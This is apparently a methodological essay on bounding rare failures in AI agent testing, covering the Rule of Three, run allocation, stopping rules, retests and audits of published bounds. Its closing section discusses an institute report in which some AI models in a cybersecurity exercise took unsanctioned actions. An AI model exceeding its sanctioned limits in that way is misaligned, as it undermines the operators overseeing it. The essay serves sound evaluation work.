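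The group of four would need 1,440 runs instead of 90 to match the 34,560 attempts made with 64 agents. The groups of 8, 16 and 32 would need 720, 360 and 180. At the published speeds, these runs would take about ten minutes on S-Bus, 19 minutes on Redis and two and a half hours on PostgreSQL, not counting the resets between runs. Strengthening the weak evidence for small groups would therefore have taken little time, at least with scripted clients.

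Attempts cost more with language models, so the tester may have to divide a fixed number of attempts. The table shows two ways to divide 66,960 attempts on one backend.

| | Equal runs | Equal attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs with 4 agents | 90 | 558 |
| Runs with 64 agents | 90 | 35 |
| Bound per attempt, 4 agents | 0.139% | 0.022% |
| Bound per attempt, 64 agents | 0.0087% | 0.022% |
| Bound per run, 4 agents | 3.3% | 0.54% |
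| Bound per run, 64 agents | 3.3% | 8.6% |

Equal numbers of attempts minimize the highest of the five bounds per attempt, but they give the largest group a much higher bound per run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reach a related result for tasks with several stages. When successes are very rare, the most efficient test divides its attempts equally among the stages that limit the agent's chance of finishing, with almost none for stages the agent nearly always passes. A tester comparing agent counts can similarly leave out a group size that nobody plans to use.

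Allocating runs by number of conflicts suits a claim about the version check, but it can leave too few runs. A bound of 0.1% per conflict requires 3,000 conflicts. At the rates and run lengths in Exp. SCALE, that takes 12 runs with four agents but only one run with 64. A single run can't show how much results vary between runs, so the plan also needs a minimum number of runs at every agent count. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the Rule of Three to plan this number and calls for a few hundred runs in each cell to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

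Because of limited budgets, testers usually do the opposite. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared groups of 1, 3, 5 and 10 agents. The smaller groups talked for 200 rounds, but the groups of ten stopped after 30, and each model had only two runs at that size because of the cost. If a failure had occurred in neither run, the exact upper bound on its rate would be 78% per run. Any failure that takes more than 30 rounds to develop could not have appeared in the groups of ten.

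### What a single execution can support

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of agent counts, from 2 to 100. Each agent received part of the data for a problem, and the group had to communicate to find the answer. The 30 tasks had three levels of difficulty. Level III tasks, such as sorting a list divided among the agents, require information from every agent. *SILO-BENCH* tested three models and three ways of communicating, and ran each task once in every combination, for 1,620 runs in total.

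The zeros here are counts of successes, but the arithmetic is the same. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, the success rate on Level III tasks fell as follows:

| Agent count (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success rate, Level III | 36.2% | 17.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |

Each combination of task, way of communicating and agent count was run only once. If that run failed, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. The results can support a claim about an average over tasks. Ten tasks and three ways of communicating give 30 runs with 50 agents, and with no successes among them, the bound on the average success rate is 10%. If a task's three runs always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent trials and the exact bound would be 26%.

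Even 30 may be slightly too high. The 36.2% for two agents matches 21 answers out of 58, but no whole number of answers out of 60. The published average across the three levels is also consistent with one missing two-agent run at Level III.

The bound also depends heavily on whether the unit is an answer or a run. Liu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of agents that submit the right answer, and call a run successful only if every agent does. If all 1,500 answers from 30 runs with 50 agents were wrong, the Rule of Three would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate per answer. But agents in the same run exchange information and can copy one another's mistakes, so the 10% bound per run is more defensible.

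The data in the table can't distinguish a sudden collapse after N = 20 from a continuing gradual decline. Up to N = 20, the success rate falls slightly more slowly than 1/N. If it then fell in proportion to 1/N, it would be 2.3% with 50 agents and 1.1% with 100. Assuming that the agents in a run succeed or fail together, the chance that all 60 runs at those two sizes fail would be about 35%.

Five of the ten Level III tasks also had no successes at any agent count. If those five were too hard for the model, only 15 of the 30 runs with 50 agents had a realistic chance of succeeding, and the bound for the other five tasks is 20%.

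The decline is well supported, since all three models did much worse with 100 agents than with two on the same set of task types. But each agent always received the same amount of data, so larger groups also faced larger problems. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of problem size by giving all the data to a single agent. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent's success rate on Level III fell from 80% on the data for two agents to 10% on the data for 100. The limit of 100 rounds, after which a missing answer counted as wrong, probably mattered little, since failed runs lasted only 12.7 rounds on average.

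Liu and colleagues then report that the group loses 100% of the single agent's success rate on Level III, with both 50 and 100 agents. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 30 single-agent runs at each problem size. With the data for 50 agents, the single agent succeeded in 8 of 30 runs and the group in none. This difference would rarely arise by chance (the one-sided p-value is 0.2%). With the data for 100 agents, the single agent succeeded in 3 of 30. Two equally capable systems would produce a split of 3 to 0 in the single agent's favour about 12% of the time, so the reported loss of 100% at that size could be due to chance.

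## How to plan and write up a zero-event result

A tester should choose the highest tolerable failure rate before deciding how many trials to run. That rate depends on how heavily people will use the system. If a deployment has 1,000 exposures a day and its operator can accept one failure a day, the tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a limit ε, the tester needs n trials without a failure, where, in the form that Chang gives,

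n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

| Exposures per day | Failures the operator can accept | Tolerable rate | Exposures needed without a failure |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | One a day | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 million | One a day | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 10 million | One a day | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| 10 million | One a year | 1 in 3.65 billion | About 11 billion |

An upper bound that looks negligible may still be too high for a busy system. Khan's bound of 7 × 10^-6 per conflict allows 70 accepted stale writes a day in a deployment with 10 million conflicts a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would require testing about 70 times as many conflicts as he did.

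Scripted clients can reach some of these numbers. At Khan's published speeds, 3 million attempts by groups of 64 clients would take about 2.6 hours on S-Bus and 41 hours on PostgreSQL, not counting resets. Language models are much slower. In Exp. ORI-Isolation, four agents took a median of 131 seconds to complete 40 writes with the check on, so 3 million writes would take about 114 days if the runs followed one another. Testing 11 billion exposures that way is impractical, so for a rate that low the operator needs either other evidence, such as a proof, or a way to find and repair stale data.

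The table assumes that every trial is an independent exposure and that the detector never misses a failure. If a share c of attempts are exposures, the detector catches a share s of failures, and the design effect is D, the tester needs about

n = 3D / (εcs)

attempts. With c = 0.25, s = 0.8 and D = 2, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 30,000 attempts instead of 3,000.

A pilot of the control arm can supply c. In Khan's Workload-B, 92% of unprotected commits were stale, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 per stale commit would require about 3,240 protected commits, even if commits were independent. At 16 commits per trial, that is 203 trials, compared with the 40 Khan ran.

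### Good systems often fail a zero-failure test

A system whose true failure rate is below the limit can still fail during the test. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is half that, the system has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) limits both the chance of accepting a system that is too unreliable and the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. It sets the expected true failure rate at half the acceptable limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a tester could run about 19,400 trials and accept the system if it failed at most 12 times. A system at the limit would pass 5% of the time, and one at half the limit about 82% of the time. This takes 6.5 times as many trials as a test that allows no failures, but a tester who expects a few failures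 should plan for them.

A sample can also be too small to contain the event being studied. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examined how models behave when a tool fails at low rates set by the experimenters. At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, each of the 90 cells had 50 trials, and the tool never failed in any of them. The absence of failures is not evidence about the models, since even a cell at 1 in 1,000 had a 95% chance of containing none. The paper calls this an "Empty-Tail Artifact" and recommends counting the events at the rarest rates before interpreting a curve. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a cell needs 2,995 trials to have a 95% chance of containing at least one tool failure.

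### Stopping early without breaking the bound

The exact bound normally requires a sample size fixed in advance, but a record with no failures is an exception. Suppose the tester recalculates 3/t after every trial t and may stop at any time, as long as no failure has occurred. The bound falls with each trial, so if the true rate is p, it stays at or above p until t passes 3/p, and every claim up to that point is correct.

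To make a false claim, the tester must get past trial 3/p without a failure. The probability of such a long clean run is less than

(1 − p)^(3/p) < e^(−3) ≈ 5%

Checking the results often does not increase the risk of a false claim, because every false claim requires the same long run of trials without a failure. If the failure rate varies between trials, the argument still holds for the average rate so far. A false claim then requires no observed failures after the expected number has passed 3, which again happens less than 5% of the time.

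This protection ends with the first failure. Once the count includes failures, the bound can rise as well as fall, so it may drop below the true rate at several different times. A tester who wants to keep checking after a failure needs the confidence sequences that Chang recommends. If one of 2,995 planned trials fails, the tester can instead run all the trials and report one failure, which gives an upper bound of about 0.16%.

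Restarting the count after a failure is not a valid alternative. Chang calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but that applies only to the *first* 299 trials. If the tester restarts the count after each failure, the same system has a 37% chance of producing 299 consecutive clean trials somewhere in 1,000. A tester who keeps going is certain to get such a run eventually, after about 1,900 trials on average.

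Discarding failed runs can have a similar effect. Suppose a tester plans 100 runs, drops two because of timeouts and sees no failures in the other 98. The exact bound is 3.0% per run. If both dropped runs had contained a failure, the bound would be 6.2%, and the tester should report that figure too. Khan's rules excluded under 2% of runs. If all the excluded runs in an experiment had failed, its true failure rate would be at least the excluded share, however many runs it included.

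Testers also retest systems after trying to fix them. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If five attempted fixes change nothing and each is followed by a fresh test, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. A developer who reports only the last test would present that pass as if it came from a single test at 95% confidence.

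The remedy is to divide the 5% among the rounds in advance. With five rounds at 1% each, each round needs 4,603 clean trials instead of 2,995 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the tester doesn't know how many rounds there will be, they can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each round after that.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, document their retests well. They built a program that makes routine decisions for a phone-support agent, then rebuilt it twice to fix problems the previous test had revealed. Each time, they froze the program before drawing new test tasks at random. They report all three sets separately and publicly recorded every test before seeing any result. Fresh tasks matter because a developer can fix a system for the old test without making it better at anything else.

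### When each event starts a new count

Some testers have good reason to continue after an event because they want to know whether anything new will appear. Vatsa and Eiers sort each conversation into "states", such as which checks the support agent has yet to make, and need to know when they have seen nearly all of them. By their rule, if 150 conversations in a row reach no new state, at most 2% of future conversations will reach an unseen one, with 95% confidence. They warn that the 95% is only approximate if testers apply the rule after every conversation, and that the count must start again when the mix of tasks changes.

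"Approximate" may be too mild a word. Suppose there are 1,000 rare states, each appearing in 0.003% of conversations, so that 3% of conversations reach one of them. Each discovery barely reduces the share of conversations that reach an undiscovered state, but it gives the tester another chance at 150 conversations in a row without a new one. The tester will almost always stop while that share is still above 2%. Vatsa and Eiers avoided this problem in their experiments by fixing the amount of training data in advance.

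A stricter rule comes from work on self-consistency, which means asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) aim to stop sampling once they can certify that a particular answer is the one the model is most likely to give. They choose that answer before sampling, but they must also rule out a more likely answer that hasn't appeared yet.

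An answer with probability u stays unseen for t samples with probability (1 − u)^t. If there were only one such answer to worry about, the running bound would be enough. To cover all unseen answers at every possible stopping time, Ota and colleagues find the smallest u for which

(1 − u)^t / u ≤ α

where α is the error they allow for this step. Dividing by u gives each answer an error allowance of α times its own probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so the total allowance is at most α.

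With α = 5%, the upper bound on the probability of each unseen answer is 2.2% after 300 samples and 0.29% after 3,000, compared with 1% and 0.1% for an answer named in advance. The same method works for failures if each trial can produce only one kind. A tester who names a failure before the trials therefore gets a bound two to three times lower than one who picks it afterwards from the kinds that didn't occur. But the method bounds each unseen kind separately, and many rare kinds could still add up to a high total.

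### Auditing a published bound

Readers can quickly check a published bound by multiplying it by its stated number of trials. The result should be close to 3 for the Rule of Three, 3.7 for a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval or 3.8 for a two-sided Wilson interval. Most of Khan's bounds pass, including those for 590 attempts in Exp. E, 9,304 injections in Exp. CSV and 200,880 attempts in the backend comparison.

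Two of the paper's bounds, multiplied by their stated sample sizes, give 6 rather than the 3 used in the Rule of Three. The paper reports 3.57 × 10^-4 for 0 of 16,800 step logs and 3.0% for the 200 trials of Exp. SR. Each bound matches a sample half the stated size, and each discrepancy has a plausible explanation.

Half of the 16,800 logs came from runs without the monitoring program, so they don't count towards a claim about its safety. Half of the 200 trials may have used fresh writes. Khan's mistake was probably leaving out the denominator, not miscalculating the bound. In a later test, Exp. DR-1, he reports 200 stale and 200 fresh writes separately, so a reader can calculate the 1.5% bound.

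The pooled totals are harder to use because they share data. All of them come from four experiments: the backend comparison (200,880 attempts), its rerun with Rust adapters (136,080), Exp. PG-Contention (472,750) and Exp. SCALE (74,400).

| Published total | Experiments included | 3/n |
|---:|---|---:|
| 275,280 | Backend comparison, SCALE | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 809,710 | Backend comparison, Rust rerun, PG-Contention | 3.7 × 10^-6 |
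| 884,110 | All four | 3.4 × 10^-6 |

The backend comparison appears in every row, so these are not three independent confirmations. A paper should publish one total, chosen for the claim it supports, and list what went into it.

Some of Khan's labels look like mistakes. Besides labelling 427,308 rejected writes as "commits", he says in a passage on statistical threats that all 884,110 attempts belong to the backend comparison. His conclusion attributes another 456,802 attempts to dedicated-shard comparisons, in which each agent has its own record. That number is 884,110 minus 427,308. It includes 45,442 attempts from PG-Contention, and half of SCALE's attempts were on a shared record.

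A calculation error can also make a system look worse. Khan estimates the risk of a crash in the 5 milliseconds before S-Bus copies a logged read to its other servers. He multiplies a crash rate of 10^-5 per second by the 0.005 seconds and by a 10% chance that a write is under way, and reports 5 × 10^-9 failures "per agent-second". But the seconds cancel, so the result is a probability per read. He then multiplies it by 131 seconds to get the risk per step, although 131 seconds appears to be the median length of a whole ten-step run. With one read per step, the risk would stay at 5 × 10^-9, less than a hundredth of the 7 × 10^-7 he reports. All these figures depend on assumed rates.

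### A reporting template

The table lists what readers need in order to judge a zero, with the entries for PostgreSQL and four agents in Khan's backend comparison.

| Item | Why it matters | PostgreSQL, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | The zero covers nothing outside it | PostgreSQL accepts a write although another record that the client read has changed |
| Exposures | Attempts that can't fail lower the bound without adding evidence | 2,160 attempts, no observed conflicts |
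| Runs and seeds | Attempts in the same run may share a cause | 90 runs (30 tasks, three times each); Khan mentions no seeds |
| Control arm | It shows that the failure could occur | None for this workload |
| Detector sensitivity | A missed failure looks like a success | Khan gives no figure |
| Bound, method and sidedness | "95%" can mean 3/n or 3.8/n | Exact, one-sided 95%: 0.14% per attempt if attempts are independent, 3.3% per run; no bound per conflict |
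| Values per cell | A pooled bound can hide a weak cell | One of 15 cells; 0.26% per attempt if all 15 bounds are to hold together |
| Exclusions | The missing runs may contain the failures | None apparent, since the total matches the plan |
| Stopping rule | Restarts and retests raise the error rate | Equal cells suggest a fixed size; a smaller pilot came first |
| Untested conditions | Readers will otherwise assume that the zero applies to them | Conflicting writes, gaps of seconds between reading and writing, a team's own adapter |

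The tester should write the event definition before the first trial. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a procedure for certifying that a system is safe to release, calls for one rule to determine whether an output contains a failure and another to determine whether that kind of failure has appeared before. Without the second rule, a developer could dismiss an awkward failure as another case of a known one.

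The plan should also specify the choice of interval. Khan states that he uses two-sided Wilson intervals for ordinary counts and the one-sided Rule of Three for zeros, but the method then depends on the results.

A weak summary of the PostgreSQL result would be: "PostgreSQL prevented every stale write by four agents." It implies that there were stale writes to prevent. A sound version is longer:

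> PostgreSQL 17 accepted no stale writes in 2,160 attempts across 90 runs with four clients (one-sided 95% upper bound 0.14% per attempt if attempts are independent). No conflicts were observed in these runs, so the result does not show how PostgreSQL 17 handles them.

Words such as "maximum" can also mislead. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk", but the true rate can be higher. "Upper 95% confidence bound" is more accurate, though clumsier.

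### Rewriting an institute's zero

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, five of the seven models in the cybersecurity exercise took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. This zero is easy to overstate, for example by writing in a headline that the five models stayed within their limits.

The exact upper bound for 0 in 44 is 6.6% per run, but it isn't valid here, because the results determined which models belong in the group. Suppose seven models have ten runs each, and every model has a 6% chance of taking an unsanctioned action in each run. At least five of the seven will have clean records about 29% of the time. Pooling those clean records gives a bound of 5.8% or less, which is below the true rate.

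Separate bounds for each model avoid that problem but are much weaker. Five models shared 44 runs, so at least one of them had eight runs or fewer. With the 5% divided among all seven models, the upper bound for that model is at least 46%. The runs were not fully independent either. A version that follows the template would be:

Investigators found no unsanctioned actions by five of the seven models in 44 runs of one cybersecurity exercise. At least one of the five had at most eight runs, too few to rule out that it would take such actions almost half the time. What earlier agents had left behind also affected some runs.
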